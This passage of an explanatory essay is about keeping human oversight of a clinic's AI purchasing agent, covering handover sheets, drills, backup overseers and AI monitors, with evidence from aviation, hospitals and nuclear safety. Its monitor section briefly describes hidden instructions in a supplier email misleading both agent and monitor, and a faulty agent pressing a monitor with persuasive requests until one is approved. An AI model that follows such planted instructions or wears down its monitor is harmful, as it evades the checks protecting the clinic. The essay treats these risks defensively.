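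Becker and Hvide attribute these losses to the absence of what was special about the founder, not to the disruption of changing leaders. If they are right, even a perfect handover document would have saved few of these companies. Their explanation probably matters less for the clinic, because somebody can teach the pharmacist which alerts are false, whereas a founder's drive and contacts are hard to teach. The situation is worse when a founder also oversees the company's agents, since the company may lose its sales and its oversight in the same week.

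Losing a leader can also help. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) used stock-market reactions to the deaths of chief executives and concluded that many of them had been reducing their company's value. Company value tended to rise when an old chief executive died. The clinic's overseer approves $900 orders without opening them, so a properly prepared successor might well do the job better.

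### How many developers a project can lose

Programmers have their own measure of dependence on key people. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it from the record of who changed each file. Their program gives every developer a score for each file they have worked on:

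$$\text{score} = 3.293 + 1.098\,F + 0.164\,D - 0.321\,\ln(1 + A)$$

$F$ is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, $D$ is the number of changes they have made to it, and $A$ is the number everyone else has made. A developer counts as an author of the file if the score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file. The program then removes the developer with the most files, then the next, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. Suppose a project has 100 files, and Ana is the only author of 40, Ben of 35 and Chloe of 25. If Ana leaves, 60 files still have an author. If Ben leaves too, only 25 do, so the truck factor is two.

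A program estimated that 65% of 133 popular projects had a truck factor of one or two, meaning that the project would be in trouble if it lost that many key developers. These estimates are rough, since only 53% of the valid answers from developers agreed at least partly that their project would be in trouble without the people the program named. Developers mentioned documentation most often as something that would soften the loss, more than twice as often as an active community.

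Two later studies looked at what happens when a project loses all its key developers:

| | Popular projects | Broader sample |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all their key developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Of those, found a new key developer | 41% | 27% |
| Rescues that relied on one new developer | 86% | 96% |

The first column comes from *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019), and the second from *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024). The gap between 16% and 90% is too wide for popularity alone to explain. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if somebody else was still changing the project a year or more later. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had made no changes for a year as gone, so their figure probably includes many projects that people had finished or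 dropped.

These survival rates don't transfer well to oversight. An abandoned program keeps doing what it did before, and a rescuer can take a year to study it, as over a third of the rescuers in the 2019 study did, but the clinic has only days. In about half of the surviving projects, every rescuer had already contributed before the key developers left, which favours cross-training. Nearly all the rescues also replaced one indispensable person with another, so if the pharmacist takes over permanently, the clinic will need to start training her successor the same month.

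Of the 33 rescuers who answered a survey, five named lack of access to the project's main code repository as a barrier, and seven named lack of time.

AI has made the truck factor harder to trust. When an agent writes a new file and a developer accepts it unread, the record may list the developer as its creator. The formula then gives them a score of at least 4.391, which is enough to count as an author. In *The Substrate Collapse*, Wheeler (2026) argues that this makes every such measure meaningless and that no reweighting can fix it. That claim is too strong without data, and Wheeler offers no new data. Some developers still read what they accept, so the link between authorship and understanding may be weaker but still exist.

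Wheeler's argument applies more strongly to the clinic. Every large order carries the overseer's approval, whether or not she read it, so the approval log doesn't show who understood the order. Wheeler would test understanding directly, by checking whether people can predict what a system will do in a new situation, find where to make a change, and explain why it works as it does. The owner could test the pharmacist in all three ways.

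### What the overseer never wrote down

The clinic's records show what the agent bought, when and for how much. Much of what the overseer knows is missing from them.

She knows why she set the limits. Suppose she chose $4,000 a day because a higher limit could empty the account just before the clinic pays its staff. A successor who doesn't know this might raise the limit during a busy week and leave the clinic unable to pay wages.

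The current overseer knows which alerts are false alarms. For example, one supplier updates its catalogue every Monday, and the agent reports a sudden price change each time. A successor who doesn't know this might stop the agent every Monday, or learn to ignore price alerts and miss a real error, such as a price with an extra zero.

She also knows which tasks the agent has started but not finished. It may have cancelled an order for dressings with one supplier and be waiting for another to confirm a replacement. If the pharmacist stops the agent then, she has to know that the order is missing so that she can place it herself.

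The agent's commitments are the easiest to overlook. For example, it may have agreed by email in January to buy 60 boxes of gloves a month until June in return for a discount. If the pharmacist doesn't know this, she may see too many gloves in the cupboard and block the next order, breaking the clinic's promise.

She could ask the agent about all this. A current model could search its emails and list its open orders in seconds, much faster than she could search a former employee's files. But it can't give her a reason that nobody gave it, and if it is faulty, its account of itself may be wrong too. The pharmacist should check the list against the suppliers' confirmations.

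In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain that so many reasons stay unwritten because a manager who delegates to a person relies on training, shared habits and conversation to convey the purpose behind an instruction. An AI agent hasn't absorbed the organisation's habits, so they argue that its overseer should state the purposes and limits explicitly before it starts work. An overseer who does this also produces much of what her successor will need. If she tells the agent that the $4,000 limit protects the payroll, the pharmacist can read the same sentence.

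### A handover sheet for the clinic

Hospitals have the best evidence on handovers because doctors hand over patients at every shift change. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) tested a method called I-PASS at nine children's hospitals in the US and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

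The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient, as before.

The trial had no randomly chosen comparison group, and errors fell clearly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also trained their doctors and observed their handovers, so a form alone might achieve much less. The trial is still good evidence that structure helps when busy people hand over something complicated.

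The clinic could arrange its sheet under the same five headings:

| I-PASS heading | What the clinic's sheet contains | Who updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | The agent is working but has confused two syringe sizes twice this week, so check every syringe order | Overseer, weekly |
| Patient summary | On a normal day it places 39 small orders worth $3,000 and one above $500. September's flu vaccine order is ten times the usual size. The $4,000 limit protects the payroll | Overseer, whenever something changes |
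| Action list | Dressings: old order cancelled, replacement not confirmed. Gloves: 60 boxes a month promised until June. Wrong syringes: return by Friday | The payment system and agent, daily, with suppliers' confirmations attached |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | Ignore Monday's price alert from the supplier that updates its catalogue. If the same order appears three times, stop the agent first and investigate afterwards | Overseer, after every alert |
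| Synthesis by the receiver | The pharmacist explains the sheet in her own words and predicts what the agent will do with three test orders | Pharmacist, monthly |

The sheet should also give the location of the emergency login, but never the password, and the phone numbers for the bank, the hosting company and the suppliers. A lawyer's succession plan has similar contents. The State Bar of California's *Succession Planning Guide* recommends a written plan so somebody can deal promptly with client files, money held for clients, court deadlines and open cases.

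An overseer who has had a stroke can't brief her successor the way hospital doctors brief each other at the end of a shift, so the clinic has to hold these conversations in advance, for perhaps ten minutes every month. The pharmacist's questions will probably improve the sheet more than careful writing by the overseer, because people are bad at noticing what they take for granted.

Every line on the sheet needs a date. If the sheet lists last spring's false alarms without dates, the pharmacist could ignore a real alarm, which would be worse than having no sheet.

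### Skills that fade through watching

The overseer may also know less each year. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's central claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills it requires. People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it, analysing it and spotting what is abnormal. The idea goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has for the rare occasion when it fails.

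This is an argument supported by a review of other people's research, much of which covers chatbots and older kinds of automation. Passi also co-wrote the laboratory study of complacent overseers, so the two works aren't fully independent. There is little direct evidence about people who have overseen agents for years, because few people have done so yet.

*Agents That Teach* (2026) describes the most relevant experiment, a controlled study in which developers who used AI help scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding than developers who did the same tasks without it. Those who handed all the coding to the AI did worst. The developers who used AI learned less, which is different from an expert losing a skill, so the result is a clearer warning about the pharmacist than about the overseer. If her training consists of approving the agent's orders, she may learn little beyond how to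 approve them.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them regular work that keeps their skills alive. At the clinic, rotation would give the overseer a rest and the pharmacist practice. On one of her monthly days, the pharmacist should switch the agent off and order the essentials herself.

The clinic's last resort is to order by hand before its six days of stock run out, so at least two people must be able to do that. They must also be able to recognise an absurd order and stop the agent. The clinic doesn't need to preserve skills like comparing glove prices if the agent is better at them than anyone.

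### The unannounced drill

A desk exercise can show whether the pharmacist knows where the emergency login is, but finding out whether the login works requires a live drill, in which the usual overseer is out of reach and the successor has to deal with a planted fault.

The staff should know that drills will happen but not when. If the owner announces the date, somebody will test the login the day before, the pharmacist will reread the sheet that evening, and the overseer will keep her phone on. Announced drills are still a good way to teach a new successor.

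Suppose the owner schedules a drill for a Wednesday in May, when the store cupboard is full. At nine the overseer goes home and leaves her phone in the owner's desk. The owner puts the pharmacist in charge and tells her the overseer is unavailable. From ten o'clock a technician feeds duplicate syringe orders into the agent's queue, after setting the payment system to discard them. The owner watches and can end the drill if a real problem occurs.

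| Measure | How to measure it | Result in May | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first duplicate to the moment the pharmacist reports a problem | 3 hours 10 minutes | Add an alert for repeated orders |
| Time to stop | From her report until the agent and all its sub-agents have stopped | 40 minutes | Add a security key to the emergency envelope, because the login asked for a code from the overseer's phone |
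| Correctness of the restart | Number of checks passed out of six | 5 | Compare open orders with suppliers' records before restarting |

The six checks confirm that the fault is gone, the limits are unchanged, no old sub-agents are running, a second person agreed to the restart, the payment system accepts the pharmacist's approvals, and the open orders match the suppliers' records. The pharmacist failed the last one. The agent had cancelled a dressings order just before she stopped it, and after the restart it ordered the replacement twice.

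Timing the two delays separately matters because they have different remedies, a better alert for noticing the fault and a faster login for getting into the system. Together they took 3 hours 50 minutes, in which the clinic's agent normally places about six orders. An agent that makes one trade a second would have made 13,800 trades in that time, so its owner would need automatic limits however well the successor performed.

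The May drill didn't test the handover message, because the owner told the pharmacist that she was in charge. A longer drill could start on a Friday with the overseer not answering. The agent would buy only from the pre-approved list until the third missed check on Sunday. The owner would then see whether the pharmacist got the message and accepted within four hours. This drill would make some deliveries late, so running it once a year is probably enough.

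Stopping an agent for practice is sometimes too dangerous, for example when it screens a bank's payments for fraud. The bank could run the drill on a copy of the system, but it would still have to test the successor's login on the real one.

Passing a few drills is weaker evidence of a successor's readiness than it seems. A successor who would fail half the time has only a 6% chance of passing four quarterly drills in a row, so a year of drills will usually reveal the problem. But one who would fail one time in five has a 41% chance of passing all four. How long each drill takes is more informative than whether the successor passes, because a rise from 10 minutes to 35 is a warning even if 35 still counts as a pass.

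At least one drill should also treat the pharmacist as unavailable, because the next person on the list is the reception manager, who may have read the sheet only once, two years ago.

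## How many overseers are enough

Everyone on the clinic's list of successors needs training, practice and a working login, so each extra person adds work. How many successors the clinic needs depends partly on whether someone has to watch the agent all the time or only respond to its alerts.

### Watching and being on call

If each person works 40 hours a week, keeping one person on duty round the clock takes 168/40 = 4.2 people. Four weeks of holiday and seven days of illness a year raise that to about 4.7, so the organisation has to employ five. To keep two on duty at all times, it needs ten.

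Being on call takes fewer people, because they can do other work or sleep until an alarm goes off. Google's *Being On-Call* gives minimum team sizes for the engineers who keep the company's services running: eight people at a single site, or six at each of two sites. Google wants these engineers to spend no more than a quarter of their time on call, and it puts two on call at once, a primary and a secondary. With week-long shifts, a team of eight meets that limit because each engineer is on call one week in four. The minimum of six per site also keeps each team from being too small.

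Google chose these numbers to protect its engineers' time, so they are weak evidence of how many people it takes to prevent an accident. Under the same quarter-time rule, a clinic would need four people to keep one on call, the same number as the overseer and her three successors. But having someone on call is useful only if the agent can do little harm before that person wakes up and logs in.

### Backups that fail together

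Suppose each of two overseers is unreachable 5% of the time. If their absences are independent, both are unreachable $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, of the time. But real absences often have the same cause, such as a flu outbreak. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event removes several supposedly independent backups at once.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a simple way to allow for this in a handbook for its risk analysts. The beta-factor model splits a component's total chance of failure, $Q_t$, into an independent part and a shared part:

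$$Q_t = (1-\beta)\,Q_t + \beta\,Q_t$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of failures that come from a common cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every component in the group. Two overseers are therefore both unreachable if a shared cause strikes or if each is missing for a separate reason:

$$P = \beta Q_t + \big((1-\beta)\,Q_t\big)^2$$

If two overseers are each absent 5% of the time and a tenth of absences share a cause, the chance that both are absent at once is $0.1 \times 0.05 + (0.9 \times 0.05)^2$, or about 0.7%. That is nearly three times the 0.25% chance if their absences were independent.

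| Overseers | Hours a year with nobody reachable, if absences are independent | The same, if a tenth of absences share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 438 | 438 |
| 2 | 22 | 62 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 44 |

A second person helps a lot in both columns. With shared causes, a third saves only 17 more hours a year and a fourth saves less than one. Halving the share of absences with a shared cause, from a tenth to a twentieth, would bring the figure for two people down to 42 hours, slightly better than adding a third person.

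The model is crude because many shared causes would remove only two people out of four, which it doesn't allow for. Nuclear plants have mostly replaced it with models that do, but the NRC still considers it useful where data on shared causes are scarce. Nobody has published such data for people who oversee AI agents, so the figure of one tenth is a guess.

Analysts look for common causes of failure in what components share, such as their environment, manufacturer or maintenance. If overseers share an office, one fire or virus can make them all unavailable. If they share a login provider, one outage can lock them all out, and if they share a public holiday, they may all be away at once. A shared employer can go bankrupt, dismiss them all on the same day, or press them all to ignore the same problem.

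The supplies manager at the clinic in another town can't help in a login outage if both clinics use the same login provider, even though that manager has a different office and employer. Something similar happened in 1998 at Sequoyah, a nuclear plant in Tennessee. Some of its backup water pumps were driven by an electric motor and others by a turbine, but pumps of both kinds failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. Freezing the agent's card by phone is a useful backup because it needs no login.

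### What a second pilot is worth

Airlines have the longest experience of putting a second qualified person beside the first. Doctors who certify pilots often use the "1% rule", which allows a pilot in a two-person crew up to a 1% chance a year of sudden incapacitation. Evans (2009), in *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots*, a presentation for the UN's aviation agency, derives it in five steps:

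1. Airlines should have no more than one fatal accident, from any cause, in $10^7$ flying hours.
2. A single system, such as the engines or the pilots, should cause at most a tenth of these, or one in $10^8$ hours. Most pilot-related accidents come from errors, so medical causes get a tenth of that, or one in $10^9$ hours.
3. On a one-hour flight, only the first and last three minutes are critical, which is 10% of the time. At any other point, the second pilot is assumed to take over safely.
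4. During the critical minutes, the second pilot fails to take over safely once in 100 times. Only one incapacitation in 1,000 therefore causes a crash.
5. Each pilot can then have one incapacitation in $10^6$ hours. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly $10^4$, so the limit is about 1% a year.

On these assumptions, adding a second pilot cuts the risk to a thousandth of what it would be with one. The weakest number is the second pilot's failure rate of one in 100. In a simulator study published in 1984, the second pilot failed once in 400 times, but doctors raised the rate to one in 100 because the pilots in the simulator had expected something to happen.

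Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Refreshing the "1% Rule"*, re-examined the rule for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had not adopted it. Assuming two-hour flights with 3% of the time critical, they calculated an accident rate about a third of the original estimate. They also questioned the assumption that a pilot left alone during cruise adds no risk. Canada already allows a 2% annual risk of incapacitation, and 5% for a pilot who flies with a certified safety copilot.

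Pilots' actual incapacitation rate is well within the limit. In *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots*, Evans and Radcliffe (2012) counted 40 incapacitations, on or off duty, among 16,145 British professional pilots in 2004, a rate of 0.25%. They call this a minimum because they relied on reports. Men in their sixties had five times the risk of men in their forties. Far more pilots, 4.3%, were temporarily unfit to fly at some point in the year.

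In Australia, pilots of large airliners became incapacitated on about one flight in 34,000, usually with minimal effect, according to *Pilot incapacitation occurrences 2010–2014* by the country's transport accident investigator, the ATSB. In private and other general aviation, where pilots often fly alone, 70% of cases affected the flight. An earlier ATSB study, *Pilot Incapacitation*, covers 98 cases from 1975 to 2006. Ten ended in fatal accidents, and the pilot was flying alone in all ten.

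The leading cause of pilot incapacitation in large airliners was stomach illness, which both pilots could get from the same meal. Pilots on the same flight therefore eat different meals, which the ATSB considers an effective defence.

Airline pilots pass regular medical examinations, so a typical overseer is probably somewhat less healthy. But even if overseers collapsed at several times the pilots' rate, sudden collapse would be a small part of the clinic's problem, because its overseer is asleep for a third of every day and on holiday for four weeks a year. She also has nobody ready to take over, and the thousandfold benefit depends on a second pilot who is awake, trained and already at the controls.

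### One pilot awake and one asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, for two to two and a half hours at a time. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), prepared for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, concluded that nobody can currently show that this is as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

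One reason is that pilots are good at noticing when a colleague is unwell. In an older simulator study, they took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Cameras and eye trackers are less accurate, and a program that looks for illogical inputs has nothing to check while the autopilot flies. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but might not recognise that a pilot was confused if he or she was still talking.

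A sleeping pilot is a poor substitute for one who is awake. Research suggests that people can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. The project's simulator tests found no such effect on crew performance, but few people took part. Crews did have trouble working as a team again after the interruption. In 80% of crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several thought they had briefly nodded off.

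A person working alone also has no one to check their decisions. In one test, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to, and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back.

The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned monitoring systems, so the study leaves open whether better technology could make it safe to have one pilot alone at the controls during cruise. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, now plans to develop and evaluate such technology in cockpits that still have two pilots. Any later reduction in crew would depend on data from those flights.

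The clinic can tolerate a sleepy stand-in much better than an airliner can, because its agent places only about one order every 35 minutes. A pilot who loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet may have 15 seconds to put on an oxygen mask.

### Two controllers on the night shift

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, was controlling both planes from Zurich, and its controller on duty noticed the danger too late. Germany's BFU found in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that Skyguide's managers had for years tolerated having one controller work at night while the other rested.

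Technicians were also working on the telephone and radar systems that night, Swissinfo reported, and he had only a temporary phone line. Managers might have accepted either a lone controller or a night of maintenance on its own, but the maintenance removed some of his backups when he had no colleague to help him.

The Ueberlingen collision happened 50 seconds after the first automatic alert in the Boeing. The Boeing's copilot had left for the lavatory behind the cockpit 12 seconds before that alert, and was back in his seat within half a minute. A controller resting in another room had no realistic chance of waking up, understanding the situation and helping in time. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the controller's job had needed at least two people, and that Skyguide later used three.

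Nine years later, in the early hours of 23 March 2011, two airliners approached Washington's Reagan National Airport and got no answer from the tower. The only controller there had fallen asleep on his fourth night shift in a row. The pilots were in contact with a regional radar centre and landed safely by announcing their positions on the radio, as pilots do at airports without a working tower. The US transportation secretary ordered a second controller for the night shift, and the FAA soon added one at about two dozen other airports.

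A lone overseer who is overloaded can be more dangerous than one who is absent, because people and machines still follow the overloaded overseer's instructions. The sleeping controller at Reagan did less harm than the overloaded controller at Überlingen. Pilots at Reagan had a procedure for a silent tower, which worked as an absence default. At Überlingen, the Russian crew's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, but the controller told them to descend and they obeyed him. If he had said nothing, the automatic advice would probably have kept the two aircraft apart.

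### When a second checker adds little

The Überlingen crew had two sources of instructions and no clear rule about which to follow. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the collision-avoidance system when it conflicts with the controller. The clinic settles the same question by letting anyone on its list stop the agent, because a stop overrides an order to continue.

Each new overseer also adds an account that someone could steal, although limiting the account to stopping the system reduces the damage a thief could do. Two people who share a task may each do it less carefully because the other is there.

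Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research on this practice. It found 13 studies, only three of them good, and only one of those three showed fewer errors, according to an editorial by Pfeiffer (2020). None of the 13 showed a difference in harm to patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the same title.

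*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes one older study that did find a benefit. Errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 drugs given, but the researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered in practice.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replies that the review mainly shows a lack of good studies, and recommends using double checks selectively. That is a fair reading of 13 mostly weak studies, but it also implies that hospitals have spent a great deal of nurses' time on a safeguard without knowing whether it works.

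Double checking may disappoint largely because of how the second person checks. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows the first one's answer and only has to agree. Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses on children's wards and found that primed checks were very common and no better than a single check, according to the abstract in IVTEAM's *Double checking and medication administration errors*. Nurses also skip checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads or the lack of a second nurse, according to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*.

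Suppose a careful person at the clinic catches 80% of bad orders. Two such people, checking independently, would miss $0.2^2$, or 4%. If the second just agrees with the first, they miss 20%, the same as one person alone. They also miss about 20% if they check independently but each relaxes because they have a partner and catches only 55%. A second check is therefore worth having only if the clinic can keep it independent and make both people take it seriously.

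The clinic could send the second person the stock records and ask how much to order, without showing them the agent's request or the overseer's decision. This takes several minutes, so the clinic should reserve it for orders above $3,000, which it already holds overnight. If two people had to approve every $900 box of gloves, both would probably start approving requests without opening them.

### One person whom nobody checks

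The medication studies are about mistakes by people who want the patient to get the right drug, so they are poor evidence about someone who wants to do harm.

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings airliner left the cockpit while the plane was at cruising altitude. His copilot, who had hidden a mental illness from the airline, locked the door and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain couldn't get back in because the door was built to keep out hijackers. Within days, EASA recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, but a year later it let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks.

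The clinic's only administrator login keeps out most thieves, but it also keeps out anyone who might discover a fraud like Gerald Cotten's at QuadrigaCX.

AI agents make this worse by removing people who might have objected. A dishonest purchasing manager used to need a clerk to type the orders, and the clerk might have asked why the clinic was buying from the manager's cousin. An agent may flag the purchase too, but the clinic can't rely on that if the overseer writes the agent's instructions. Someone who directs a hundred agents instead of one has far more power, but no more colleagues who could refuse to help.

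Checking the overseer's honesty calls for a different kind of second person than covering her absence. A stand-in must be quick to reach and able to run the agent, while a reviewer can work slowly and needs only permission to read the records, so a thief would gain much less by stealing the reviewer's access. The bookkeeper could spend an hour a month checking new suppliers, changed limits and the largest approvals, and report to the owner. This costs little, and the overseer remains just as responsible because she still makes every decision herself.

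### An AI system as the second overseer

An AI monitor could read all 40 of the agent's daily orders without its attention lapsing on routine ones, such as those for gloves. It would cover the 128 hours a week when the overseer is off duty, for a tiny fraction of what five employees cost.

A machine can watch an agent more easily than it can watch a pilot, so Rutten and colleagues' doubts about using machines as a second watcher in the cockpit apply less here. A pilot may do nothing for an hour while cruising, and the signs of a stroke are in the face and voice. Everything the clinic's agent buys has to go through the payment system, where a monitor can see it. Rutten and colleagues also expected that machines could cross-check some predictable tasks, and most of the agent's orders are predictable.

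If the agent and its monitor use the same company's model, both may make the same mistake. For example, if the agent reads "box of 100" as a single syringe, the monitor may too. A supplier's email with hidden instructions could also mislead both. These shared errors are more dangerous than a shared outage, which is mostly harmless because it also stops the agent from placing new orders. The monitor should therefore use another developer's model and compare orders with the stock records before reading the agent's explanation. Even then, two models trained on similar text may share a weakness, as Sequoyah's pumps did.

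A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of orders would hold about 146 a year, or roughly three a week, and most of those could wait until morning.

Letting a monitor also approve requests is more controversial. The argument for it is that a good model would probably judge a $900 order better than a person approving it on her phone while standing in line, and would be available at three in the morning. The argument against it is that a faulty agent or a thief could keep sending the monitor persuasive requests until it approved one. The monitor would also face no consequences for being wrong.

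For this clinic, the answer depends on which power the monitor would hold. A monitor can safely hold an order or stop the agent, because a mistake does little harm and a person can reverse it. It should not count as one of the two people who must agree to restart the agent or raise its limits. Approvals are less clear-cut. If the owner lets the monitor approve orders up to $1,000, the owner has in effect raised the agent's limit from $500 to $1,000, with an automatic check. That may be sensible, but the decision is the owner's, and the clinic still owes the suppliers for any orders the monitor approves.

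Accountability is harder to share than authority. If an automated monitor fails, the clinic can replace it but can't discipline it, and a supplier can't sue it. Some legal scholars want to change how the law treats autonomous systems, but for now a monitor adds oversight without adding anyone who must answer for what it misses. The EU's AI Act will also require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people, so a monitor for those systems could assist the overseer but not replace her.

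The clinic could introduce its monitor while people are still doing the job, as EASA plans to do with cockpit technology. For six months the monitor would flag orders without holding them, and the owner would plant a few bad orders to compare what the monitor and the overseer catch. The owner should also test that the monitor's stop works, because OpenAI's automatic stop failed when it was needed.

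### What the clinic's stakes justify

| What the agent does | What it could do in the 35 minutes a woken person may need | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Compares suppliers' prices for next year | Nothing costly | One overseer, and the agent stops when she is away |
| Orders the clinic's supplies | Place about one order, within a $4,000 daily limit | One overseer, a trained stand-in, and a third person elsewhere who can stop it |
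| Screens a bank's payments for fraud | Make thousands of wrong decisions | Two people on duty round the clock, about ten staff in all, with automatic limits |

The clinic doesn't need somebody watching the agent all night. Five watchers at $60,000 each would cost $300,000 a year, while the agent's small orders come to about $1.1 million. The watchers would save more than they cost only if they prevented the agent from wasting more than a quarter of that money.

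A stand-in is much cheaper. If the pharmacist spends 16 days on training and drills, at $400 a day, she costs $6,400 a year. If the overseer disappeared, the agent could spend at most $12,400 before the third missed check brought in the pharmacist: $8,000 before the first missed check, then $4,400 from the pre-approved list. Without a stand-in, it could spend $25,600 in fourteen days.

If this happened once in ten years, the saving would be worth only about $1,300 a year, well below the cost of the pharmacist's time. Most of her value comes from covering ordinary absences. Without a stand-in, the agent would be stopped or limited to buying from the list during the overseer's four weeks of holiday each year. The outside supplies manager adds less, but is the only one of the four who would still be reachable if the building flooded. The clinic should add the monitor for the nights and the bookkeeper's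 monthly review, and then add no more overseers.

Some organisations won't find anyone suitable. They should then limit what the agent can do until they could bear the worst loss it could cause before anyone stopped it. Suppose the pharmacist resigns and the clinic can afford to lose about $12,500. Lowering the daily limit wouldn't be enough by itself, because the agent could still spend $17,600 on listed essentials and vaccines before it stopped. If the clinic cut the daily limit to $1,500 and also made the agent stop after seven days without an answer, it could lose at most $12,200. The agent would then do about half of its usual buying, and staff would do the rest by hand.

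The agent should first lose the powers whose effects nobody can reverse, whatever the daily limit. Without a second overseer, it shouldn't pay in advance, add suppliers or delete records. The clinic can have the payment system make these cuts automatically whenever fewer than two people have passed a drill in the last six months. If the cuts aren't automatic, the owner will probably leave the limits as they are, planning to replace the pharmacist soon.

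A sole trader may have no colleagues, but two sole traders could each hold a login that can only stop the other's agent, much as lawyers who practise alone name each other to close their offices. A trader who can't find such a partner should give the agent a lease that expires at the end of the working day, and renew it each morning after reading what the agent did the day before.
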